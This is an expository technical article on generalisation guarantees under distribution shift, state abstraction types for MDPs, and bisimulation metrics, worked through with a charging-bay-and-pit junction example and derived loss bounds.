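# Out-of-distribution generalisation guarantees and their limits under unrestricted distribution shift

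## Distribution shift, guarantees and the idea of treating a new input as a familiar one

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine learning system to perform well on inputs unlike those it trained on. A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training examples and the process that produces the inputs when the system is in use. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut collects cases in which such a shift did harm. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital. A self-driving car's failure to identify a pedestrian crossing the street away from a crosswalk contributed to a 2018 collision in Arizona.

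Good test scores are somewhat reassuring, but researchers would like a guarantee, meaning a proved bound on error or lost reward that holds for every environment satisfying stated premises. The value of such a guarantee depends almost entirely on its premises. It helps to begin with the case of no shift, which learning theory handles well.

### What an ordinary guarantee covers

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the simplest version. Take a finite collection H of classifiers and N labelled examples, each drawn independently from one distribution D. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of those N examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from D wrong. If

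N ≥ [ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the two errors differ by at most ε, for every classifier in H at once.

For a single classifier chosen in advance, each example is an independent trial that ends in a mistake or no mistake. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials differs from its mean, shows that the chance of a gap above ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). But a learning algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the data, so the proof must cover every classifier it could pick. Adding up the failure chances gives 2|H|e^(−2Nε²), and the condition on N keeps this sum at or below δ. With a million classifiers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 3,823 examples are enough. Neural networks have real-valued weights, so they have infinitely many possible settings. For them, Zhao replaces the count |H| with finer measures of capacity, but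 the claim keeps the same form.

The theorem holds whatever D is, which sounds generous. Yet the same D has to supply both the training examples and the fresh ones. This is the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption (independent and identically distributed), and it is the premise that a shift removes. Zhao writes the damage as a separate term. If P is the training distribution and Q the one met in use, then

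error under Q = error under P + Δ(P→Q).

More data from P reduces the uncertainty about the first term on the right but does not affect the second. As far as the theorem shows, a classifier with 1% error under P could have any error rate under Q. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, traces this to the infinitely many functions that agree with the training data but differ elsewhere.

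### What can shift for a classifier

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Formally, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, say an input belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. For example, if a camera films only by day, night scenes are outside the support of its footage distribution.

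The meaning of "out-of-distribution" varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term to any test set whose joint distribution of inputs and answers differs from that of the training set. In a narrower sense, it describes a single input that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. The narrower sense is more useful for what follows, because a test set can differ from the training set in its proportions without containing any unusual inputs.

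In covariate shift, the kinds of inputs or their frequencies change, but the correct answer to each input stays the same. If a skin-lesion classifier moves to a clinic with older patients, for example, any given photograph still warrants the same diagnosis. A change of the labelling rule, also called concept shift, changes the correct answer to the same input, as when a tax office's new rules can make an expense claim invalid that was valid last year.

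These two definitions are clearly separate over the support of the training distribution, but not outside it. Chen and Xia point out that a distribution fixes the probability of each answer given an input only up to sets of inputs that have probability zero. Where training had no support, we can therefore assign any answers without changing the training distribution, and no amount of training data could confirm that the rule has not changed there. Their remedy is to pair test inputs with nearby training inputs and compare the answers within each pair, which already treats a new input as a version of a familiar one.

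*Contextures* (2025), a thesis on representation learning, considers only subpopulation shift for foundation models, the large models that companies train on very broad data. Subpopulation shift is a covariate shift in which the support of the test distribution lies inside that of the training distribution. The thesis justifies this restriction by arguing that so large a training set will rarely miss anything, and that people seldom use a model on a wholly new distribution without further training. This may be an adequate working assumption about average performance, but it is a shakier premise for a guarantee, which has to hold in difficult cases too. Plaut's objection seems right for any deployed system, because the world keeps changing and an agent can meet situations that were not even possible when it was trained.

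*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Plaut has a good objection: the world keeps changing, so an agent can meet situations that were not even possible when it trained.")*

### What can shift for an agent

A classifier answers once. An agent acts, and its action helps to decide what it meets next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities: the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference to those chances. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

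V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The agent often receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe variety among environments as a family of MDPs, with a "context" that picks out one member and stays fixed for an episode. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the seed of the level; agents usually train on 200 levels and then face the full range. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four things that a context can change, and driving supplies an example of each:

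- Starting states: the car begins its journeys in another city.
- Observations: the same road looks different at night.
- Dynamics: the same pressure on the brake stops the car later on ice.
- Reward: the passenger wants to go somewhere else.

A change in observations alone resembles covariate shift, since the right action in the underlying state stays the same. Changes in dynamics or reward are worse because they can make the right action wrong in a state that looks exactly as it did in training. When that happens, inspecting the input will not reveal the problem.

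### Restricted and unrestricted shift

Naming the kind of shift does not yet settle how much of it a guarantee must withstand. For that one needs a set of test environments, E, and a measure of the worst result within it. Ye, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the largest expected loss over the set, and Zhao does the same:

worst-case error = the largest error of f in any environment e in E.

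A guarantee is an upper bound on this quantity. Adding an environment to E can raise the worst case but never lower it, so each addition makes the bound weaker or harder to prove.

A restricted shift belongs to a stated set, such as changes of background only, or changes of at most 0.1 in any transition probability. If E contains only the training distribution, the ordinary theory applies. An unrestricted shift is one about which nothing is assumed, so E contains every environment, and Ye and colleagues regard generalisation in that case as clearly impossible. Between these extremes, someone has to choose which shifts to include, and that choice is not a mathematical one. Zhao warns that too narrow a set may leave out the shift that matters in use. A proof that covers only new backgrounds, for example, is of little use to a hospital that has bought a new scanner.

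### Encode, compare, act

Many methods for coping with shift share one scheme:

1. Encode the new input x as an internal representation φ(x).
2. Find what φ(x) lies close to among the representations of familiar inputs.
3. Act as was right there.

Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, built a robot controller that follows these steps literally. They first trained an image encoder on frames from human demonstrations, without using the actions. They then stored each frame's representation with the demonstrator's action. Given a new image, the controller finds the k nearest stored frames and averages their actions, weighting a frame at distance d in proportion to e^(−d).

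Given 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors, the robot succeeded 80% of the time on doors from the demonstrations and 40% of the time in novel scenes. The strongest baselines succeeded 53.3% and 3.3% of the time. The scheme can therefore help a system generalise somewhat beyond its data, though the success rate halved in novel scenes. The method is still used for comparison. *RE4* (2026), a paper on robot imitation, runs it with k = 1, so the robot copies the action from the nearest frame.

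The weights depend only on the differences between the stored frames' distances from the new image. If two stored frames lie at distances 1 and 2, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the weights are exactly the same at distances 101 and 102. The controller therefore produces an action for an image that resembles nothing in its demonstrations just as it does for one that resembles them.

Most systems do not store such a list of examples. A neural network that computes its action from φ(x) makes the comparison implicitly, to the extent that nearby representations lead to similar outputs. Other methods give several states one shared description, or measure how close states are by their rewards and transitions, as bisimulation metrics do. All of these methods rely on two premises.

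The encoder premise is that φ places a new input x near the familiar inputs that x resembles in the respects that matter. The closeness premise is that inputs with nearby representations call for the same good action. Pari and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm implicitly assumes the closeness premise. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) adopt a graded form of it called local generalisation, which says that the loss from using the right action for a similar input is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

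An example from Plaut shows how the premises depend on each other. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would ordinarily carry about the same risk of cancer, but suppose the risk jumps for any spot above 3 mm. An encoding that records size as a plain number places the two spots close together, so the closeness premise fails. A subtler encoding would place them far apart and make the premise true. If any encoding is allowed, we can nearly always make the closeness premise true by separating inputs that call for different actions. But the encoder premise then becomes harder to satisfy, because placing a new input correctly may require knowing what the agent was trying to find out.

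### The junction example

A small MDP based on the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues illustrates these ideas. One action leads to high reward forever, and the other leads to low reward forever.

An agent stands at a junction and can turn left or right. One exit leads to a charging bay, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a pit, where it receives 0 forever. Moving off the junction gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the bay is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the value of a turn that is certain to reach it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the rewards start one step later.

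| Junction | Turning right | Turning left | Value of right | Value of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey walls | Bay | Pit | 9 | 0 |
| Blue walls | Pit | Bay | 0 | 9 |
| Worn grey walls | Bay with probability 0.9, otherwise pit | Pit | 8.1 | 0 |
| Red walls | Never seen in training | Never seen in training | Unknown | Unknown |

An agent that treats the worn grey junction as an ordinary grey one turns right, which is the best it can do. It expects to earn 9 but earns 8.1 on average, so its forecast is off by 0.9. Regret is the gap between what a reference policy would have earned and what the agent earns. If the reference is the best policy, the agent's regret is zero despite the forecast error.

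The scheme still gives an answer at the red junction. Suppose the encoder records only the colour of the walls, as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. Pure red is about 221 units from mid-grey and about 361 from pure blue, so the agent treats the junction as grey and turns right. But these distances give no information about where the exits lead. Turning right earns the agent 9 if the junction is a repainted grey one, but leaves it in the pit for ever if it is a repainted blue one.

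## State abstraction: when two situations can share one description

An agent that treats the worn grey junction or the red one as grey gives two places the same description. The theory of state abstraction gives conditions under which this is harmless, assuming we know every state and what each action does there.

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s of an MDP to an abstract state φ(s). It merges two states if it maps both to the same abstract state. The agent receives only φ(s), so it must behave the same way in all the states that φ merges. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent needs to know how far along the hall it is, but not how far it is from the side walls. If the hall is N squares wide and M long, an abstraction that keeps only the distance along it reduces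 N × M states to M without worsening the agent's performance.

### The smaller MDP

Merging states turns the original MDP, the "ground" MDP, into a smaller abstract one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, build it by averaging. Each ground state g gets a weight w(g) between 0 and 1, and the weights within each abstract state add up to 1. For an abstract state x and an action a,

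R_φ(x, a) = Σ w(g) R(g, a)

T_φ(x′ | x, a) = Σ w(g) · P(the next state lies in x′, given g and a),

where both sums run over the ground states g that φ maps to x. A planner then finds the best policy for the abstract MDP, and the agent follows that policy in the ground MDP by looking up φ(s) at each step. The loss at s is V*(s) − V^π(s), where V* is the value under the best possible policy and π is the policy that came from the abstract MDP.

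Suppose φ merges the grey and worn grey junctions with equal weights. In the abstract MDP, turning right reaches the charging bay with probability 0.95, so its expected value is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. The true values are 9 at the grey junction and 8.1 at the worn grey one. The abstract MDP therefore describes neither junction correctly, but its best action, turning right, is still correct at both.

The weights can be chosen freely, and different weights can lead to different policies. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found advantages in weighting each state by how often a suitable policy visits it in the long run.

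### Five conditions for merging

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five types according to what merged states must have in common. Its definitions use action values. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent acts optimally after a.

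*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a later paper by the same three authors (Walsh, Li and Littman), sets out what each kind of merging preserves. The table lists the types from strictest to loosest.

| Type | Merged states must share | Best policy of the abstract MDP | Q-learning on abstract states |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | The reward for each action, and the probability of moving to each abstract state | Optimal in the ground MDP | Converges to an optimal policy |
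| φ_Qπ | Q^π for each action, under every policy π | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_Q* | Q* for each action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the action it ranks highest is optimal |
| φ_π* | The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Each condition implies the ones below it. (For the step from φ_model to φ_Qπ, "every policy" has to mean every policy that treats merged states alike. Two merged states may lead to two further merged states, and a policy that acts well in one of those and badly in the other would give the first pair different values.)

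An agent with a φ_model abstraction, also called bisimulation, can still predict its rewards and next abstract state under any plan. With φ_Qπ, it may lose those predictions but can still evaluate any policy. For example, suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, another gives a reward of 1 a step later, and the agent's actions make no difference in either. When γ = 0.9, the two states have the same value, so φ_Qπ can merge them, but φ_model cannot because their models differ.

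Some new junctions distinguish φ_Qπ from φ_Q*. Suppose turning right at one of them leads to a bay where the agent must press a button at every step to collect its reward. An optimal agent presses it, so the Q* values match those of the grey junction and φ_Q* can merge the two. But a policy that turns right and never presses the button earns 9 from the grey junction and 0 from the new one, so φ_Qπ must keep them separate. An agent using φ_Q* can no longer evaluate bad policies, but it can still determine how much reward it would lose from each wrong turn if it acts optimally afterwards.

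φ_a* also discards the values of all actions except the best one. If a left turn leads to a dim bay that pays 0.5 per step, turning left is worth 4.5 instead of 0. Turning right is still best and worth 9, so φ_a* can merge this junction with the grey one. At the worn grey junction, turning right is also best but is worth 8.1, so only φ_π*, of the five types, can merge it with the grey one.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience without building a model. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the highest-rated next action. Under φ_a*, inferior actions can have different values in two merged states. Their estimates settle if the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but may keep moving if its behaviour changes, because that alters how often it visits each state.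 In both cases the estimates average values that lie below the shared optimum, so the best action still has the highest estimate.

The failure of φ_π* is harder to see because merging grey with worn grey does no harm at either junction, only one step earlier. Suppose the agent starts in a hall with two doors. One leads to the grey junction, and the other leads to the worn grey junction and gives a reward of 0.1. The grey door is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the worn door is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.39. After the merger, both doors lead to the same abstract state, so the worn door looks better by 0.1 whatever the weights, and the agent loses 0.71 by choosing it. The same error occurs in Q-learning, which also assigns a single value to the merged state.

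The abstract states can still express the best policy here, which is to take the grey door and then turn right. Abel's thesis treats this as necessary but not sufficient for learning good behaviour. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work under φ_π*. Policy search tries out whole policies and compares the rewards they earn, so it need not assign a value to the merged state.

### Why equal value is not enough

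Under all five types, equal optimal values are not enough to merge two states. The grey and blue junctions both have an optimal value of 9, but the agent must turn right at one and left at the other. If φ merges them with equal weights, each turn reaches the bay with probability 0.5 in the abstract MDP, so the planner computes a value of 4.5 for both turns.

An agent that always turns right earns 9 at the grey junction and 0 at the blue one. If it turns right with probability p, it earns 9p at grey and 9(1 − p) at blue, so for any p it loses at least 4.5 at one of them. Changing the weights or training for longer does not help, because the agent's input is identical at the two junctions.

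An encoder trained only to predict V* could merge the two junctions and still make perfect predictions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the general trade-off, in which a representation with too little information keeps the agent from ever reaching the optimal policy and one with too much slows its learning.

An MDP homomorphism merges state-action pairs, so it can treat the two junctions as the same problem with the labels swapped. Turning right at the grey junction and turning left at the blue one could then count as one abstract action, "go to the bay". This shrinks the planning problem, but the agent still has to see the colour of the walls to know which way to turn.

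### Merging states that are only similar

Exact equality is rare. One of the test problems that Abel and colleagues used was a randomly generated MDP with 100 states, in which no two states had the same optimal action values, so an exact φ_Q* abstraction merged nothing. They therefore allow φ to merge s₁ and s₂ if

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the policy from the abstract MDP satisfies, at every state s,

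V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps.

1. **Errors in the abstract values.** Let D be the largest gap between a ground action value and the corresponding abstract one. Averaging over merged states adds an error of at most ε. The abstract value also depends on abstract values one step later, which are off by at most D and count γ times as much. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
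2. **The cost of one choice.** The planner picks the action with the highest abstract value. That value may be too high by D, and the value of the truly best action may be too low by D. One such choice therefore costs at most 2D, or 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. **The cost of all choices.** The agent chooses in this way at every step. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γL, which gives the bound.

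Abel and colleagues write steps 1 and 3 as inductions over the number of time steps, which leads to the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This sum, called the horizon factor, is the total weight of all present and future steps, and it equals 10 when γ = 0.9. It appears twice because forecasting errors build up over time, and so do the bad choices they cause.

The square makes the bound weak. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 200ε, and no policy can lose more than 10, so the theorem is informative only for ε below 0.05. In general, ε must be below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Merging grey with worn grey requires ε = 0.9 and gives a bound of 180, although the loss in the hall was only 0.71. The bound would be informative only if the right turn at the worn junction failed less than about 0.56% of the time, but it fails 10% of the time.

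Abel and colleagues give bounds for three other kinds of similarity. Below, |A| is the number of actions and |S_φ| is the number of abstract states.

| What is similar in merged states | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values, within ε | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| Rewards within ε_R, and probabilities of reaching each abstract state within ε_T | 2[ε_R + γε_T(\|S_φ\| − 1)] / (1 − γ)² |
| Each action's share of the sum of the Q* values, within ε | 2ε[\|A\|/(1 − γ) + k] / (1 − γ)² |
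| Each action's share of the sum of the e^Q* values (a Boltzmann distribution), within ε | 2ε[\|A\|/(1 − γ) + εk + k] / (1 − γ)² |

In the last two rows, the sums themselves may differ by at most kε between merged states. Two of the rows have a complicated history or a flaw.

The bound for rewards and transitions originally had (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Taïga et al., 2018) found a mistake in the proof and improved the result to the form shown here, which appears in Abel's thesis. The bound depends on the number of abstract states because a small difference in each transition probability can add up over many destinations. With 1,000 abstract states, the bound multiplies ε_T by 999.

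The Boltzmann bound seems to lack a valid proof. The published argument replaces e^Q with 1 + Q, which is a poor approximation unless Q is small. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and two states have action values (10, 0, 3) and (10, 3, 0). The sums are equal, so k = 0, and the Boltzmann shares differ by less than 0.001. The proof's intermediate inequality would then imply that each action's values in the two states are within 0.03 of each other, but for two of the actions they differ by 3.

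Abel and colleagues also measured the actual loss in five small problems with γ = 0.95. They solved each problem, merged states with similar Q* values, and ran the resulting policy. In a ten-state chain, merging did not reduce the policy's value. In Taxi, where the agent delivers passengers, the policy kept its full value up to an ε of about 0.025 and then became much worse. They attributed this to the task having a single goal, because the agent earns no reward once the abstraction loses a detail it needs to reach that goal.

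Performance on the random MDP declined smoothly because it has many nearly optimal policies. One of the abstractions illustrated for it uses ε = 0.5, where the bound on the loss is 400 but the largest possible loss is 20. The experiments are encouraging for approximate merging, but the theorem cannot explain results at such a large ε.

With ε = 0.05, a state worth 0.04 is similar to states worth 0 and 0.08, but those two are not similar to each other. The result of merging therefore depends on which pair is merged first, so Abel and colleagues randomised the order. Abel's thesis describes an alternative, which is to sort action values into bins of width d and merge states whose values fall into the same bins. The order then no longer matters, and the loss is at most 2d/(1 − γ)², but states with nearly equal values are not merged if a bin boundary falls between those values.

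### What the theorems assume

The bounds hold for every state of any finite MDP, provided that φ meets the stated condition for every pair of states it merges. The condition concerns the true action values, or the true rewards and transition probabilities, so checking it requires knowing the MDP. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, therefore places such criteria in the planning setting, where the model is available. Because an agent that already knows Q* has little need for an abstraction, the theorems are more useful for describing what a good abstraction must preserve than for finding one.

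They do not cover how φ was chosen. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose between candidate abstractions when data are limited. A coarse abstraction pools more experience in each abstract state, which reduces the error from small samples, but it may merge states that differ. Their selection method has a finite-sample guarantee under assumptions about the candidates.

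Walsh and colleagues transfer an abstraction to new MDPs. Their algorithm solves source MDPs drawn from a distribution and keeps any state variable that matters in at least one. It ignores the remaining variables in a target MDP from the same distribution. In their example, a grid world with a colour and a counter as extra variables, the φ_a* version keeps only the two position coordinates and planning stays optimal, while the φ_π* version keeps just one coordinate and planning fails. The guarantees require many source MDPs. Walsh and colleagues warn that with few sources or an unusual target, the retained variables may not be enough. The method again assumes an unchanged distribution, here over whole environments instead of single examples.

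At the red junction, neither kind of result helps. An encoder that maps red to grey meets the condition with ε = 0 if the junction is a repainted grey one. If it is a repainted blue one, the smallest possible ε is 9, and the bound rises to 1,800. Since ε is the largest difference over all merged pairs, this one junction then makes the bound useless for every other state too. The training data are the same in both cases, and an estimate of ε from them would omit the red junction.

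## Bisimulation metrics: measuring how differently two states behave

A bisimulation metric assigns a distance to every pair of states, whereas an abstraction only merges them or keeps them apart. The distance is zero if the two states behave identically, and it grows with the differences in their rewards and in the states they lead to. If a new state is close to a familiar one by this measure, we can prove that treating it as the familiar one loses little reward.

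### The bisimulation relation

The metric builds on φ_model, the strictest of the five conditions for merging, which computer scientists had already studied under the name of bisimulation. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, adapted the idea to processes that move at random, and Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to MDPs in 2003. Suppose we sort the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy, for every action a,

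R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every class C,

where P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state lies in C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

Giving each state its own class always satisfies the definition but merges nothing, so the useful bisimulation is the one with the fewest classes. The algorithm for finding it starts with all the states in one class. It then splits any class whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching the current classes, and repeats this until nothing splits. In the junction example, the first round separates the charging bay, the only state with a reward. The pit and the grey, worn grey and blue junctions all have different chances of reaching the bay, so the second round gives each of them its own class.

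Finding the coarsest bisimulation of an MDP with a finite list of states takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, but that cannot be right for an MDP in this form.

The main problem with bisimulation is that it is brittle. Suppose a second grey junction leads to another bay, which gives a reward of 1.001 per step instead of 1. The two bays have different rewards, so they are not bisimilar. The two grey junctions therefore lead to different classes and are not bisimilar either, though the agent would lose nothing by treating them alike. Any difference in reward or transition probability, however small, has this effect. Castro (2019) remarks in *Scalable methods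 for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that probabilities we estimate from data will hardly ever match exactly.

### Turning the relation into a distance

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, replaced the two equalities with a sum of two differences:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W₁(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a); d) }.

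The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discounted Wasserstein distance, W₁, between the two distributions over next states. Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, two states are close only if they are similar under every action.

W₁(P, Q; d) can be pictured as the least work needed to rearrange piles of sand. Each state x starts with a pile of size P(x) and must end with one of size Q(x), and moving an amount m from state x to state y takes m × d(x, y) work. In symbols, W₁ is the minimum of Σ λ(x, y) d(x, y), where λ(x, y) is the amount that goes from x to y, the amounts leaving x add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at y add up to Q(y). *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists several other names for W₁, including "Kantorovich" and "earth mover's distance".

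When P and Q each put all their probability on one state, only one plan is possible, and W₁ is the distance between those two states. Castro proves this as a lemma for deterministic MDPs.

A simpler measure, total variation, is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all states. It ignores how far apart the states are. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out that two distributions that each put all their probability on one state are therefore at distance 1 unless the states are identical. A robot that stops at 2.000 metres and one that stops at 2.001 metres would count as completely different.

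Ferns and colleagues compared W₁ with a variant of total variation on a grid of 25 cells. The variant, which treats all pairs of states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart, was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But with a high discount factor it was of little use for merging states, because as they relaxed the tolerance, the grid went abruptly from almost no merging to a single cluster.

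### Why the definition works

The distance d appears on both sides of its definition, so it is not obvious that such a d exists. We can construct one by starting with a distance of zero between all states, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next estimate. For the bay and the pit, the estimates are 1, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and so on towards 10.

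These estimates converge because each update shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate distances. Suppose two candidates differ by at most δ for every pair of states. The reward terms are the same in both updates, so only the sand-moving terms can differ. Any plan for moving the sand moves a total probability of 1, so switching candidates changes the plan's average distance by at most δ. The smallest average over all plans therefore also changes by at most δ. The factor γ reduces this to γδ, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution, called the fixed point, from any starting estimate.

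*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) shows that after n rounds, starting from zero, the error is at most γⁿR̄/(1 − γ), where R̄ is the largest difference between two rewards for the same action. With R̄ = 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 917 rounds at γ = 0.99. The paper's version of the metric also covers pairs of states from two different MDPs.

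The resulting distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, t) ≤ d(s, u) + d(u, t). It is technically a pseudometric, because two different states can be at distance zero. Ferns and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the states are bisimilar. Unlike the bisimulation relation, the metric also gives a small distance to states that are almost equivalent. The two bays with rewards of 1 and 1.001 are 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 apart, and the grey junctions that lead to them are 0.009 apart.

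Papers do not always put these distances on the same scale. Ferns and colleagues allow separate weights on the two terms and suggest 1 − γ for rewards and γ for next states, which keeps every distance between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. Mahajan and Zhang use similar weights, 1 − c and c. Castro uses weights 1 and γ, as do Tao and colleagues. The definition above does the same, so that distances are in the same units as values. A distance that uses Ferns and colleagues' suggested weights can be converted to this scale by dividing it by 1 − γ.

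### Distances at the junctions

The table gives some distances for γ = 0.9. The "dim-bay junction" is the one from the previous section where turning right leads to the charging bay and turning left leads to a bay that gives a reward of 0.5 per step.

| Pair of states | Distance | Difference in optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Bay and pit | 10 | 10 |
| Grey and worn grey junctions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grey and blue junctions | 9 | 0 |
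| Grey and dim-bay junctions | 4.5 | 0 |
| Grey junction and bay | 10 | 1 |

The bay and the pit each lead only back to themselves, so the distance between them satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. A left turn has the same result at the grey and worn grey junctions. A right turn reaches the bay with probability 1 at one junction and 0.9 at the other, so the optimal transport plan moves 0.1 of the probability from the bay to the pit. This gives 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9 to give a distance of 0.9 between the junctions. That equals the difference between their values, 9 and 8.1.

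The grey and blue junctions have the same value, but the same turn leads to the bay at one and to the pit at the other. The distance between them is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Castro gives an example with the same structure, in which two states have equal optimal values but opposite best actions. He can make the distance between them as large as he likes by changing the size of the reward, and he concludes that the metric is too pessimistic to give useful bounds there.

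That complaint seems fair if we only want to predict values. But for an agent that copies actions, the large distance is correct, because copying the grey junction's right turn at the blue junction would lose all the reward. Castro also describes "lax" bisimulation, which can match actions with different labels, much as an MDP homomorphism does, so the grey and blue junctions are at distance zero.

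The last two rows of the table are better evidence of the metric's pessimism. A sensible agent never turns left at the grey or the dim-bay junction, yet the distance of 4.5 between them comes entirely from that turn. The grey junction is as far from the bay as the pit is, because turning left there leads to the pit, while an agent at the bay goes on collecting rewards.

The red junction could be at distance 0 or 9 from the grey one, depending on where its exits lead. The definition does not use colour, so measuring colour more accurately would not help.

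### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem about the metric is that, for all states s and t,

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

Ferns and colleagues prove the inequality with value iteration, which computes V* in rounds. It starts with V₀ = 0 and sets Vₙ₊₁(s) to the largest value, over actions a, of R(s, a) plus γ times the average of Vₙ at the next state. The inequality holds for V₀. Suppose it holds for Vₙ.

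Take any action a and the cheapest plan for turning P(·|s, a) into P(·|t, a). The plan pairs each bit of probability at a state x with a bit at a state y. By assumption, Vₙ differs between x and y by at most d(x, y). Adding this up over the whole plan shows that the average of Vₙ after s differs from the average after t by at most the cost of the plan, which is W₁. The values of action a in s and t therefore differ by at most

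|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW₁,

and this is at most d(s, t), by the definition of d. If two lists of numbers differ by at most some amount in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most that amount. The inequality therefore holds for Vₙ₊₁, and in the limit it holds for V*.

The same steps show something more useful for an agent: |Q*(s, a) − Q*(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t) for every action a. Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar state s and copies the action b that is best in a familiar state t. Then

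Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(t, b) − d(s, t) = V*(t) − d(s, t) ≥ V*(s) − 2d(s, t).

Copying one action therefore lowers the agent's expected return by at most twice the distance between the two states, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. This is the closeness premise, proved here rather than assumed, and it has the same form as local generalisation, with a constant of 2. If the agent copies an action at every step, always from a state within ε of its own, these losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

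However, the theorem's guarantee depends on the true distance d. Two inputs that an encoder places close together have this guarantee only if the encoder's distances are at least roughly as large as d.

### Merging states within a given distance

Ferns and colleagues also used the metric to build smaller MDPs. They chose some seed states and put each remaining state in the cluster of a seed within distance ε. Each cluster became one state of the smaller MDP, with rewards and transition probabilities averaged equally over the cluster's states.

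Two members of a cluster are at most 2ε apart, by the triangle inequality, so their action values also differ by at most 2ε. The first step of the proof by Abel and colleagues in the previous section then gives

|V*(s) − value of the cluster of s| ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The same expression bounds the loss from copying, but here it bounds a forecasting error. If the agent follows the best policy of the averaged MDP, their full theorem gives a weaker bound of 4ε/(1 − γ)² on its loss.

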